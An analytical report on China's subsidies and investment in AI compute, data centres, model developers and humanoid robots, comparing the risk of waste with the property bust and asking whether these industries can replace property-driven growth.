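A compute voucher is typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, according to *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), from the US Foreign Policy Research Institute. That helps a small firm adapt an existing model, but it is at most 0.2% of the $100 million or more it cost to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

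The city risks only the value of the vouchers, since it neither lends nor owns anything. It is less clear whether the vouchers achieve much. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which one company supplies an AI model and two competing firms adapt it for customers. In that setting, compute subsidies leave customers better off only if compute and data preparation are already fairly cheap. The paper does not test this on Chinese cities, but compute there has been scarce. The start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax both raised their prices in 2026 because demand was strong and computing capacity limited, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). When chips are scarce, most of a subsidy to the people renting them can go to the chips' owners through higher rents.

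### Cheap power and land

In Inner Mongolia, wind and solar power costs data centres about 0.35 yuan ($0.05) per kilowatt-hour. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up there and invested more than 200 billion yuan in total, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so each 0.1 yuan off the price saves it about 88 million yuan a year.

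The price is low partly because northern and western China have more wind and solar power than local customers and the grid can take, so operators have to switch some of it off. Ma (2026) argues in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* that Beijing now wants data centres to use the surplus. The energy plan for 2026 to 2030 treats computing as a source of electricity demand and calls for connecting it directly to green power, which the previous plan never mentioned. The largest clusters of data centres are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where a high share of renewable power goes unused. Ma adds that China's exports of clean-energy equipment have caused a backlash abroad, which makes demand at home more valuable.

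The wording of the energy plan is better evidence for this than the location of the data centres, since those regions also offer cool air and plenty of land. Solar power alone doesn't suit data centres, because they run all night and then need batteries or other power stations. Selling power cheaply is hardly a subsidy when it would otherwise go to waste, because doing so costs the supplier almost nothing. It becomes a subsidy if officials order a low price for power that somebody else would have bought, because the generator, often state-owned, then loses revenue or other customers pay more.

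Local governments that provide cheap land pay for it in lost revenue. The property bust has probably reduced that loss, because land that developers no longer want for flats isn't worth much more than its price as an industrial site.

### Government orders

The Chinese government buys about $5.6 billion of AI products and services a year, according to Beraja and colleagues. They also cite their earlier finding that government contracts for facial recognition stimulated innovation. A purchase is a subsidy only if the buyer overpays or has no use for the product, in which case the loss comes out of the budget of the agency or state firm that placed the order.

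Some developers rely heavily on public-sector orders. Zhipu installs models on customers' own machines, which public bodies prefer for privacy. In the first nine months of 2025, telecom companies, most of them state-owned, provided 13.6% of its revenue from these installations, and other public-sector clients provided 29.4%, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, an analysis of the two start-ups' prospectuses.

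### The 2 trillion and 4 trillion yuan plans

State telecom firms build data centres with profits and borrowed money, then rent out the capacity. If the capacity goes unused, shareholders lose money, and the state is the largest shareholder. Two widely quoted figures from 2026 concern a large expansion of this kind of construction.

In June, Chinese agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, according to Bloomberg's sources in *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres, and Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the chips. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. The total excludes spending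 by Alibaba, Tencent and other private companies. Adding related work on the power grid would bring it to at least 5 trillion yuan. The plan was at an early stage and could change.

*China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, points out that officials had already projected this sum, about 2 trillion yuan over five years, when they published guidelines on data infrastructure in January 2025. But they were forecasting the total investment the programme would bring about. Bloomberg's sources described who would pay for it, and if they are right, the central government would carry far more of the risk than the forecast implies.

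In July, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, forecast 4 trillion yuan of direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. A spokesperson said the money would come mainly from enterprises and leave a great deal of room for private investors, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). "Enterprises" includes state-owned ones, so China Mobile's spending would count.

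The two figures cover the same kind of building over roughly the same years, and the 2 trillion yuan is probably part of the 4 trillion, so they shouldn't be added together. In that case, about half of the 4 trillion would come from the state-led programme and the rest from private companies and others, though neither the NDRC nor Bloomberg's sources have explained how the figures fit together. Trivium considers the 2 trillion small because it is about $60 billion a year, compared with the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies were due to spend in 2026.

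Computing is one of the "Six Networks" that Beijing wants to build to raise domestic demand and steady growth. The others are water, power grids, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics, and the NDRC expects the pipes alone to cost about 5 trillion yuan. AI infrastructure is therefore also economic stimulus. A new data centre brings orders to builders, cable makers and server factories, and it adds to investment in the year of construction even if nobody rents the machines. With fixed-asset investment falling, officials have a reason to build data centres that has little to do with AI. The 4 trillion yuan comes to 800 billion a year, or about half a percent of GDP.

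### Who finances the model developers?

The companies that train China's leading models get most of their money from private sources. Alibaba and Tencent pay for AI mainly out of their profits from online shopping, games, advertising and cloud services. ByteDance, which owns TikTok's Chinese sister app Douyin, pays for it mainly out of advertising profits. A state-backed investor owns 1% of one of ByteDance's Chinese subsidiaries, which gives the state influence but provides very little of ByteDance's funding. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, has relied on venture capital and on Alibaba, which bought roughly a third of the company in early 2024.

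High-Flyer, the hedge fund of DeepSeek's founder, funded the company until 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. In DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised about 50 billion yuan, the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion and the national AI fund 1 billion, or 2%, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). Fortune (2026) had suggested a much larger state role in May, when it reported that the national chip fund would lead the round and described the money as coming from the Chinese government. The state did get better terms than the other investors, because the AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, while the others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages and have no votes, according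 to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

The state's share was larger in the second round, which reportedly raised about 105.5 billion yuan in the autumn. Tencent and CATL contributed the most, about 9.6% each. China Mobile and a company under Citic Securities, a broker whose largest shareholder is state-owned, provided about 7.7% each, and China Telecom also took part, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. China Mobile's share comes to roughly 8 billion yuan, eight times what the AI fund had invested in the first round.

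Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Robyn Mak, a columnist at Reuters Breakingviews, wrote that private capital had become harder to raise as American investors withdrew, and that government money was going to "hard tech" such as chips and aerospace. Zhipu raised HK$4.3 billion but needs much more. It spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development in 2025 on revenue of only 724 million yuan, according to Zhipu AI's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. It plans to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai. ChinaTalk calls Zhipu a favourite of state funds and says MiniMax has sought less government money. Tencent has invested in both start-ups, and Alibaba has invested in MiniMax.

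Little of this is subsidy. The AI fund, China Mobile and the Citic company all received shares in DeepSeek for their money. The AI fund supplied only 2% of the first round, and China Mobile and the Citic company together supplied about 15% of the second. DeepSeek's valuation rose within months from more than 350 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), to about 615 billion.

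Chinese AI developers probably receive more in indirect subsidies than in direct ones. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, and Zhipu's five biggest suppliers in 2025 were all cloud companies. When the state helps a data centre with power, land and loans, these developers can benefit through lower prices for rented computing power, which would not appear as a subsidy in their accounts. Alibaba and Tencent may benefit too, since Ma suggests that China's large technology companies spend less on data centres partly because they can use state-backed ones.

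### Why the totals are unreliable

The announcements of recent years add up to about 7.55 trillion yuan. The three national funds in the table account for 1,404 billion. According to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025), the venture fund's three regional funds have more than 50 billion yuan each, or more than 150 billion together. The rest is the 2 trillion and 4 trillion yuan for computing.

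Much of that money is counted twice. The AI fund's 60 billion yuan is already included in the chip fund's 344 billion, the regional funds are part of the trillion-yuan venture fund, and the 2 trillion is probably part of the 4 trillion. Most of the rest is a target or a forecast. The firmest sums are the chip fund's registered capital and the 100 billion yuan of central money in the venture fund. Together they come to 444 billion yuan, about 6% of the apparent total. Much of this 444 billion will go to chip factories and to industries unrelated to AI.

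Totals of state support also overstate subsidies when they include the full price of shares the state buys. Global Trade Alert's *Plan to establish a CNY 1 trillion National Venture Capital Guidance Fund*, an entry in a database of trade policies, lists the fund under subsidies. If a fund pays 100 million yuan for shares that a private investor would value at 80 million, the subsidy is 20 million, and counting the whole purchase overstates it fivefold.

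Other errors make the totals too low. Lists of funds and plans leave out discounts on power and land, and the bad loans that banks have agreed to tolerate. The IMF's estimate that industrial policy costs 4% of GDP includes cheap credit and land, but it covers every favoured industry and gives no separate figure for AI. The final cost will also depend on how many start-ups fail, and a fund with a 20-year life may not have to account for those losses until the 2040s.

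## Is AI money being wasted as property money was?

Some AI money is being wasted. Local governments have built AI data centres that attract few customers, and investors have backed robot makers with almost no sales. Some of the incentives are the same ones that led cities to build too many flats. But the sums are much smaller than in property, and households have little at stake. By late 2026 China was also short of good computing capacity, even though much of its lower-quality capacity stood idle.

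### Why local governments build the same things

The Communist Party promotes local officials partly on results it can measure, such as investment and tax revenue. The technology commentator 赛格大道 argues in *全国500座智算中心* (2026) that data centres suit this system well. Their cost and number of server racks are easy to report, and their openings make the news. An official can therefore meet every target with a data centre that loses money, because profit depends on other numbers, such as how many hours of chip time the operator sells and what each answer from a model costs to produce.

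The losses also come late. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026) reports that a cluster of ten thousand AI chips usually takes six to eight years to earn back its cost. Local leaders seldom stay in one post that long. The cost often falls on a local government financing vehicle that expects the city or a state bank to rescue it, which economists call a soft budget constraint. A private owner who runs out of money has to sell the chips to somebody who can use them, but a borrower that can count on another loan may keep them for years, as many failing developers kept their land.

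Local governments make the problem worse by copying industrial policies. In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used language models to sort 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and found about 770,000 industrial policies. Provinces and cities issued more than four-fifths of these. Cities followed their superiors' choice of industries more closely if they were poorer or if their leaders faced more competition for promotion, and this tendency has grown since 2013. When a leader moved to a new city, its policies came to resemble those of the leader's previous city.

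Cities that copied industrial policies attracted smaller and less productive firms than the pioneers did, with lower revenues and profits, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China’s Industrial Policies*, a summary of the study. Part of that gap may exist because the copying cities were already weaker. The policy documents in the study also stop in 2022, before the rush into generative AI.

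Xi Jinping complained about the same habit at a meeting on urban development in July 2025. He said new projects were always AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025).

Most provinces have since gone ahead anyway. Their 31 plans for 2026 to 2030 mention AI more than 1,400 times, and 23 of them include building or reorganising computing facilities, according to 贺 and 郭's *超1400次高频提及 地方“十五五”规划点题人工智能*. People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) describes these as different paths suited to local resources. Some differences are real. Ningxia, for example, requires new computing centres to get at least 80% of their electricity from green sources. But 119 of China's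 293 prefecture-level cities also named AI in their own plans and 113 named chips, according to figures that 赛格大道 cites, and it seems unlikely that so many cities have an advantage in making chips.

### Idle data centres and scarce computing power

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Beijing encouraged local governments to build AI data centres, and companies raced to stockpile chips for them, according to Sixth Tone. By the end of 2024, builders had announced more than 500 projects and completed at least 150, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), which summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation. Chinese news outlets reported that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle.

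The owners of most of the new centres had planned to rent large groups of chips to companies training their own models. But only about 10% of the more than 140 firms that registered in 2024 to build large models were still active at the end of the year. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model, and more small firms gave up training their own. The monthly rent for a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips fell from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, TechSpot reported, and some owners preferred to leave their machines off.

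People still quote the 80% figure, but often apply it to something else. In 2026 the bank JPMorgan cited an estimate that up to 80% of all China's data centres might be idle. 虎嗅's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) objects that this lumps AI centres together with ordinary ones, which store data and host websites. "Idle" can also mean either that racks are empty or that the installed servers are underused. At one AI centre in western China, servers filled less than half the racks and ran at less than 30% of capacity, so customers were using less than 15% of what the centre could have provided if every rack were filled.

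A better figure comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. 赛格大道 reports that AI centres offered about 3.8 billion hours of chip time in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. 郭 treats this as the current usage rate, but it may be out of date because China's AI computing capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, according to Xinhua's *中, 컴퓨팅 파워 '규모 경쟁' 넘어 '가치 경쟁'으로* (2026).

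Demand has grown even faster, largely because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use much more computing power than chatbots. Broker research quoted in 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026) puts demand growth at 417% and supply growth at 128%. Brokers have an incentive to overstate demand because they sell shares, but rising prices support their estimates. Around Beijing, the monthly rent for an H100 server rose from 65,000 yuan in June 2026 to 96,000 in November. 经济日报's *一场席卷产业链的供需博弈* (2026) reports that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu also raised their prices for computing services, in some cases by more than 30%.

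Surplus and shortage can exist together because one centre's computing power is often a poor substitute for another's. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, attributes the mismatch to chip type, time of day and place.

Chip type matters mainly because of software. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, and moving a model to a little-known Chinese chip takes a lot of work and may fail. 郭 reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are therefore close to full and have sold new capacity in advance, while most of those with minor brands have idle machines. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) also attributes unused lower-tier capacity to software compatibility. Cluster size matters too, because training a large model takes thousands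 of chips with fast connections, whereas inference, which means running a finished model for users, can work on small groups of chips. Many centres planned for training now need inference customers.

Users want answers when they are awake, so capacity is tight at peak hours and idle at others. Zheng says there is no system of off-peak discounts to encourage customers to postpone work that can wait.

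郭's regional figures show the mismatch of place:

| Region | Share of AI computing capacity, June 2026 | Estimated share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| Northeast | 0.9% | 3% |

Western China has cheap power but few customers. Data from some remote sites takes as long as 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, which is too slow for a self-driving car. The delay hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer, so a data centre in the west with good chips can still attract customers. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia fairly close to Beijing, had about 1.2 gigawatts of data centres running in 2025. By June 2026 it had 12.5 gigawatts running or planned, according to 赛格大道.

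Ownership may explain as much of the unused capacity as geography does. Alibaba's chief executive says that almost no chips in its cloud are idle, and 郭 reports that the state telecom companies make money on computing overall. Most of the unused capacity belongs to smaller operators and local state-owned platforms, many of which still build a data center and then wait for tenants, as a property developer would. A city's unused Nvidia chips would produce more in Alibaba's cloud, so leaving them idle is misallocation within the AI industry. Chips from a minor brand might produce little anywhere, in which case buying them was a waste.

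### The humanoid robot boom

In November 2025 the NDRC, China's planning agency, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. More than 150 companies were making very similar machines, and a spokeswoman said that these could crowd out real research, according to Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025). The Party had also named the industry as one of six new drivers of growth, and local governments copy such priorities.

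Manufacturers worldwide shipped almost 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, about five times as many as a year earlier, according to 香港01's *泡沫破裂？* (2026). Revenue rose more slowly, to $740 million, so the average price fell by about a fifth, to roughly $30,000. The Hong Kong-listed manufacturer UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025. By July 2026 it had more than 13,300 pre-orders for a companion robot that costs at least 120,000 yuan, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Humanoid Robot Boom Moves to Mass Production* (2026).

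Few of these humanoid robots do productive work. Over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, education, research and collecting training data. About 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan counts only 1,200 robots sold for production work, less than 6% of the total, so many of those in factories are probably still on trial. Executives say the robots struggle with tasks outside their programmed routines, according to *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026).

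Schools and research bodies account for about 55.5% of the humanoid robot contracts won by tender, according to *一批濒临死亡机器人公司的最后挣扎* (易, 2026). Most Chinese universities are public, so part of the demand comes from the state, which also promotes the industry.

Investment has far exceeded sales. 易 puts funding for embodied AI at 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than 18 times the revenue from all humanoids sold worldwide in that period. This slightly overstates the gap, since the funding also covers other kinds of robots and pays for future products. Still, investors were counting on a great deal of growth. Funding fell to 33.3 billion yuan in the third quarter.

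At least 29 Chinese robot companies have gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since the start of 2025, according to 张 (2026), in *两年近30家机器人公司倒下*. Some of the best known date from earlier booms, around 2017 and 2021, so the count is weaker evidence about the humanoid boom than it seems. One of them, Yinghe, reached a valuation of $500 million within ten months of its founding in 2020. Its revenue in 2025 was 4.33 million yuan, and a court ordered it to repay 26.9 million yuan to a lighting manufacturer and remove the production equipment it had installed. Wujing Dynamics, which belongs to the newer wave, reportedly stopped operating eight months after it was founded, according to Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years* (2026).

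More closures and mergers are likely. Investors often recover their money when a company lists on the stock market, but 张 reports that listing has become harder. The head of a Chinese research firm expects the industry's first big reorganisation in 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027* (2026).

### How chips and data centres differ from flats

Firms commonly write off an AI chip over about five years, so two idle years use up 40% of its life, but only about 3% of a 70-year lease on a flat. This makes delay much more expensive for a data centre than for a block of flats. But the effects of a bad investment in chips also end sooner. A city that bought the wrong chips in 2024 will be due to replace them in 2029, when its surplus flats will still be holding down house prices.

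Chips are also easier to resell than property because their owners can move them to another city. Some of the best chips keep about 70% of their original price after five years, according to 郭. But that price depends on the present shortage, and H100 rents fell by more than half the last time supply overtook demand. Chips from minor brands have few buyers, and data center halls and power lines cannot be moved. Resale therefore protects the owners of good chips far more than it protects the local platforms that are most likely to fail.

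Chips are much less important as collateral than land, which firms in many industries borrowed against. *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？* (豹变, 2026) reports that loans secured on AI chips are only now becoming common, and that lenders also look for stable customer contracts. A fall in chip prices would hurt firms that rent out chips and their lenders, but few others. If this lending grows, lower rents could reduce the value of the chips and lead lenders to force owners to sell, which would push prices down further.

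Households have much less to lose from an AI bust than from a property bust. Most of their wealth is in housing, whereas they bear the losses on a data centre only indirectly, as taxpayers, bank customers or shareholders. Employees can suffer directly, and Yinghe owes at least 63 of them almost 5 million yuan in wages. But an AI bust would do far less damage to consumer spending. It would also put less pressure on the government to act. Buyers of unfinished flats could refuse to pay their mortgages, but households have no similar way to protest against an empty data centre.

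The biggest difference is size. Property and the industries that supply it produced 22% of China's GDP in 2021, while planned investment in computing networks is about half a percent of GDP a year. If half of that investment were wasted, the direct loss would be around a quarter of one percent of GDP a year, but it would fall heavily on a few weak borrowers. 赛格大道 warns that losses on data centres will worsen local debt, because the financing vehicles that pay for many of these centres already owe too much.

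### Does overbuilding pay off in the end?

Defenders of the spending point to electric vehicles, batteries and solar panels. Local governments supported far more firms than the market needed, and price wars ruined many of them. But the competition also drove down costs, and survivors such as the carmaker BYD and the battery maker CATL became world leaders. A venture capitalist quoted by 张 expects the same kind of elimination in robotics. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the American research organisation RAND, says idle data centres may be "a necessary evil" in building long-term capability, according to AIwire.

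For this to work, firms in a crowded market have to learn as they produce, lower prices have to attract many more buyers, and the losers have to close. Fang and colleagues found that industrial policies brought in many new firms but had only a weak and mixed association with productivity. Research support, equity investment and the development of industrial clusters were associated with higher productivity, while measures that encouraged broad entry were associated with lower productivity.

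Robots resemble electric vehicles most closely, because they use motors, batteries and sensors from some of the same kinds of supplier and their prices are already falling. But people knew how they would use a car long before electric ones became cheap. A factory has no use for a humanoid robot that can't do the job, even at half the price, so the industry needs better software more than it needs more manufacturers.

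The defence fails for advanced chips. Every new solar company could build another factory, but China's AI chip designers depend on a few advanced production lines that can't meet demand. Huawei takes about 43% of that output and Cambricon, another designer, about 11%, according to 赛格大道. More than ten other companies share the rest. A new designer adds no production capacity but gives programmers another kind of chip to support, which deepens the mismatch in the data centres.

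Models offer better evidence for competition, though weaker evidence for subsidies. Developers of open-weight models let rivals learn from their work, and competition has kept prices down. According to the broker research, Chinese services charge an average of 13.46 yuan per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), less than an eighth of the price abroad. Most of the firms that set out to build models in 2024 soon gave up. But each surviving developer has to train its own models, which spreads scarce chips across many similar projects. 赛格大道 also notes that companies have led the development of models, while government has been more active in data centres and chips. The success of Chinese models is therefore poor evidence for letting every city build a data centre.

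Demand for data centres caught up with supply sooner than many critics in early 2025 expected, which gives defenders of the spending one good argument. An H100 that nobody was renting then would be easy to rent out now. This argument supports cities that bought good chips too early, but not those that bought chips few people want to use.

### The campaign against "involution"

The Chinese use the term "involution" for price wars among too many similar firms, because they destroy profits without adding value. Beijing has been campaigning against them since 2025. The cabinet promised to restrain irrational competition among electric-vehicle makers, regulate price cuts and make carmakers pay suppliers within 60 days, according to Particle News' *Xi Jinping Orders Discipline in EV and AI Expansion to Tackle Overcapacity*. Prices across the economy have since begun to rise again, but the campaign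 may explain only part of the rise, because chips have become more expensive for other reasons.

Price rules have little bearing on AI data centres while rents are rising, and limits on construction matter more. Beijing wants data centres to use at least 60% of their capacity and has said that cities whose existing centres run below 50% should not build new large ones, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. Some centres in western China run at only 20 to 30%. Yet nearly 400 more AI centres were under construction or planned in June 2026, which suggests that the limits have had little effect so far.

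The NDRC's warning about robots did not stop investors either. They put almost 70 billion yuan into the industry in 2025 and more than 100 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 张 reports. Funding later slowed, but doubts about revenue seem a likelier reason than the warning a year earlier.

The campaign also works against itself, because price wars drive weak firms out of business. Limiting price cuts without making bankruptcy easier may keep those firms alive. Beijing also can't solve the problem simply by telling each province what to build. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) find in *Laboratories of Autocracy* that industrial policies imposed from above tend to fit local conditions badly and do less for growth. Competition between local officials also distorts the spread of policies, but they estimate that centralisation has done China more harm than good.

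A target for use is better than a target for construction because it gives officials a reason to find customers, but it is also easy to game. Zheng points out that a chip can be installed and assigned to a customer without steadily doing useful work, so a city could report 60% use by renting the machines to its own agencies.

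## Can AI and robotics replace the growth that property provided?

AI and robotics are too small to replace property on their own this decade. A wider group of new industries has made up for part of the lost growth, and in 2026 foreign demand for AI hardware has probably done more for Chinese growth than AI investment at home. AI could contribute more later by making workers across the economy more productive, but the most careful estimates of that gain before 2030 are small.

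### Old and new industries compared

The most detailed comparison is in Rhodium Group's January 2026 note, *China's "New" Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% GDP Growth*. It counts property, traditional infrastructure and petrol cars as old industries, and electric vehicles, batteries, solar equipment, power construction, AI and robotics as new ones. Between 2023 and 2025, the output of the old industries fell from 23% to 17% of GDP, while the output of the new ones rose from 5.5% to 6.3%.

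Most of the fall in the old industries' share must come from an actual contraction rather than growth in the rest of the economy. If GDP grew by 8% in current prices over those two years and the old industries' output stayed constant, their share would have fallen only from 23% to about 21%.

Rhodium started from the official input-output table for 2023, published in November 2025. It estimated 2025 output from other data, such as car sales and construction spending, and corrected for how much the same data had differed from the official tables in earlier years. Some of the 2025 figures are projections from the first nine or eleven months.

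The new table contains nothing new on AI or robotics. According to Rhodium Group's *Methodology of Output Calculations*, the output figures for both come from the industry ministry, a government research institute and industry associations. Rhodium estimated most AI and robotics investment by scaling up the accounts of listed chip and robot companies by market share. It may have overstated AI because it did not deduct imported AI chips, which add nothing to Chinese output. It also left out related services for most of the other new industries, so it understated them. But the gap would close only if Rhodium had missed new output worth about 5% of GDP.

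Rhodium also calculated how much the new industries would have to invest to sustain 5% growth, which it thinks requires at least 2 percentage points a year from investment. Spending adds to growth only when it rises, so a country that builds a trillion yuan of data centres every year gets no further growth from the construction after the first year. Two points of GDP is about 2.8 trillion yuan, so investment would have to rise by roughly that much each year. The new industries other than electric vehicles invested about 2.3 trillion yuan in 2025. Adding 2.8 trillion a year for five years would bring their annual investment to 16.3 trillion, about seven times the 2025 level.

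That means growth of almost 50% a year, while the output of all the new industries has been growing at about 10%. Rhodium left out electric vehicles because their fastest growth is probably over. It accepts that AI or robotics could grow quickly enough for a year or two, but not that all the new industries could do so for five years. The calculation also depends on investment in property and infrastructure no longer falling, but it is still falling.

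But the sevenfold figure depends heavily on the growth target. If investment had to supply only one percentage point of growth a year, the new industries would need to invest about four times as much as in 2025. The economy also came close to Beijing's lower target for 2026 while fixed-asset investment was falling, because exports grew so fast. This fits another of Rhodium's conclusions, that China will depend more on exports because new industries cannot generate enough investment at home.

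### Why UBS is more optimistic

The Swiss bank UBS counts many more industries as new. Its *China Outlook 2026-27* estimates that the innovation-driven "new economy" made up 15 to 20% of GDP in 2024 and contributed about a quarter of growth between 2020 and 2024. If growth averaged 5%, a quarter is 1.25 percentage points a year. The table compares this with the contribution implied by Rhodium's figures. In the table, the growth rate for UBS and both contributions are rough calculations from the published shares.

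| | Rhodium's new industries | UBS's "new economy" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP | 6.3% in 2025 | 15–20% in 2024 |
| Growth per year | about 10% | about 7% |
| Contribution to GDP growth per year | about 0.6 points | about 1.25 points |

UBS's group contributes twice as much as Rhodium's because it is about three times as large, even though it grows more slowly. If it were the same size as Rhodium's, it would contribute only about 0.4 points. The two estimates cover different years, and Rhodium's is in current prices, but the difference in how the groups are defined can account for the whole gap.

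Even the 1.25 points of growth from UBS's wider group of industries do not fully replace property. UBS estimates that the property downturn took 1.5 to 2 points off growth in 2025, and Goldman Sachs' *China's economy expected to grow in 2026 amid surging exports* puts the loss at around 2 points in both 2024 and 2025. Many industries in the UBS group were already adding to growth during the property boom, so only the increase in their contribution since then makes up for the loss.

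UBS expects the new economy's share of GDP to rise by 3 percentage points by 2030. If the overall economy grows 4.5% a year, the new economy would supply about 30% of growth, up from a quarter. More relief may come from property itself, because the sector has already shrunk and has less room to shrink further. UBS expects property to subtract only 0.5 to 1 point from growth in 2026, and Goldman expects the drag to narrow by half a point a year. Growth could therefore hold up even if AI doesn't accelerate.

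### What AI spending adds now

Building data centres and selling servers raises demand immediately, whereas using AI may raise output per worker years later. Lu Zhe, chief economist at the Chinese broker Soochow Securities, estimates the immediate effect in Yicai's *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China's GDP Growth* (2026). AI investment minus AI-related imports gives about 0.3 percentage points of growth in both 2025 and 2026. An input-output calculation, which includes suppliers, gives 0.4 points in 2025 and 0.4 to 0.5 in 2026.

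The investment bank CICC has a much higher estimate for exports alone. Its *AI链对增长的含义* (2026) estimates that AI-related exports added 1.1 percentage points to GDP growth in the first four months of 2026, up from 0.4 in 2025. The factories that exporters were building added another 0.16 points. But CICC measures growth in current prices, and in the first five months of 2026 the export prices of Chinese electronics rose 21% while volumes rose 12%. If AI products followed the same pattern, only about 0.4 of the 1.1 points came from selling more goods. That is close to Lu Zhe's estimate, although his also includes domestic effects.

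Domestic investment was weaker than exports. Spending on fixed assets in information transmission, software and IT services fell 7.1% in the first five months of 2026, after rising 8.8% in 2025. CICC attributes the difference to China's weaker chips and models, its smaller supply of private finance, and stronger demand abroad. Lu Ting of the Japanese bank Nomura estimates AI investment at a little over a trillion yuan a year, far less than property investment in the 2010s (Ji, 2026, *AI has boosted the US economy*).

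China's statistics bureau emphasises the parts of the economy that are growing. *AI applications expand, fueling China's economic growth* (高, 2026) reports that in the first three quarters, investment in making electronic circuits rose 58.7% and investment in making chips rose 14.2%. But much of that new capacity will serve foreign data centres, so it depends on how much other countries spend on AI. Exports must also keep rising to add to growth. AsiaOne reported in November that the export boom looked likely to support growth into 2027. Hui Shan, Goldman's chief China economist, was more cautious in July, saying that the contribution of AI industries might gradually decline (TechNews, *AI 產業難支撐中國經濟增速*, 2026).

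### Lower prices and fewer jobs

New industries can greatly increase output without earning much more revenue. Between 2023 and 2025, China's output of lithium-ion batteries more than doubled in volume but rose only 25% in value, so the average price must have fallen by more than a third. Solar equipment volumes rose while their total value fell by 38%, according to Rhodium Group. Investment in both industries halved as prices collapsed.

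Rhodium's comparison is also limited because its shares of GDP are in current prices, while the growth rate that governments announce is adjusted for inflation. If battery output doubles and prices halve, the industry adds to real growth but its share of GDP does not rise. Rhodium's shares therefore understate what batteries and solar panels added to real growth. They are still a good guide to the money available for wages, taxes and debt repayments, because firms pay these in current prices.

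Employment is harder to replace. Construction and property employed 87 million people in 2023, or 12% of all workers, up from 72 million in 2018. Rhodium infers large job losses since then but gives no number. Among the listed companies it surveyed, the median chip company had 830 employees and the median cement company had 20,174. Chip companies paid about three times as much per employee on average, but the typical chip company's wage bill was still only about an eighth of the typical cement company's. Cement companies may be bigger businesses, so comparing jobs per yuan of output would be fairer.

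According to CICC, each yuan of electronics exports generates 0.65 yuan of income within China, because imported parts make up the rest. Workers receive only 0.30 yuan of that income. Among manufacturing industries, only oil refining and metal smelting pay workers a smaller share of export revenue. An export boom in servers therefore adds less to household incomes than a boom of the same value in most other goods.

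Citi's *China Second-Half Outlook* (2026) reports that AI has caused few measurable job losses so far, but that fear of them is weighing on consumer confidence. The job market for graduates was already poor. In a 2026 panel discussion at Chatham House, a London research institute, the economist David Lubin recalled figures showing that starting salaries for graduates of elite Chinese universities had fallen steeply by 2023, before AI could have had much effect.

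### Who will buy what the robots make?

In the pessimistic argument, a factory installs robots, produces more and employs fewer people. Profits rise and wages fall. Owners save more of their income than workers do, so demand for goods grows more slowly than supply. The factory must then sell abroad or cut its prices. Goldman Sachs' *What advanced AI means for China's economic outlook* (2025) warned that job losses from AI could worsen deflation, reduce confidence and weaken the economy further.

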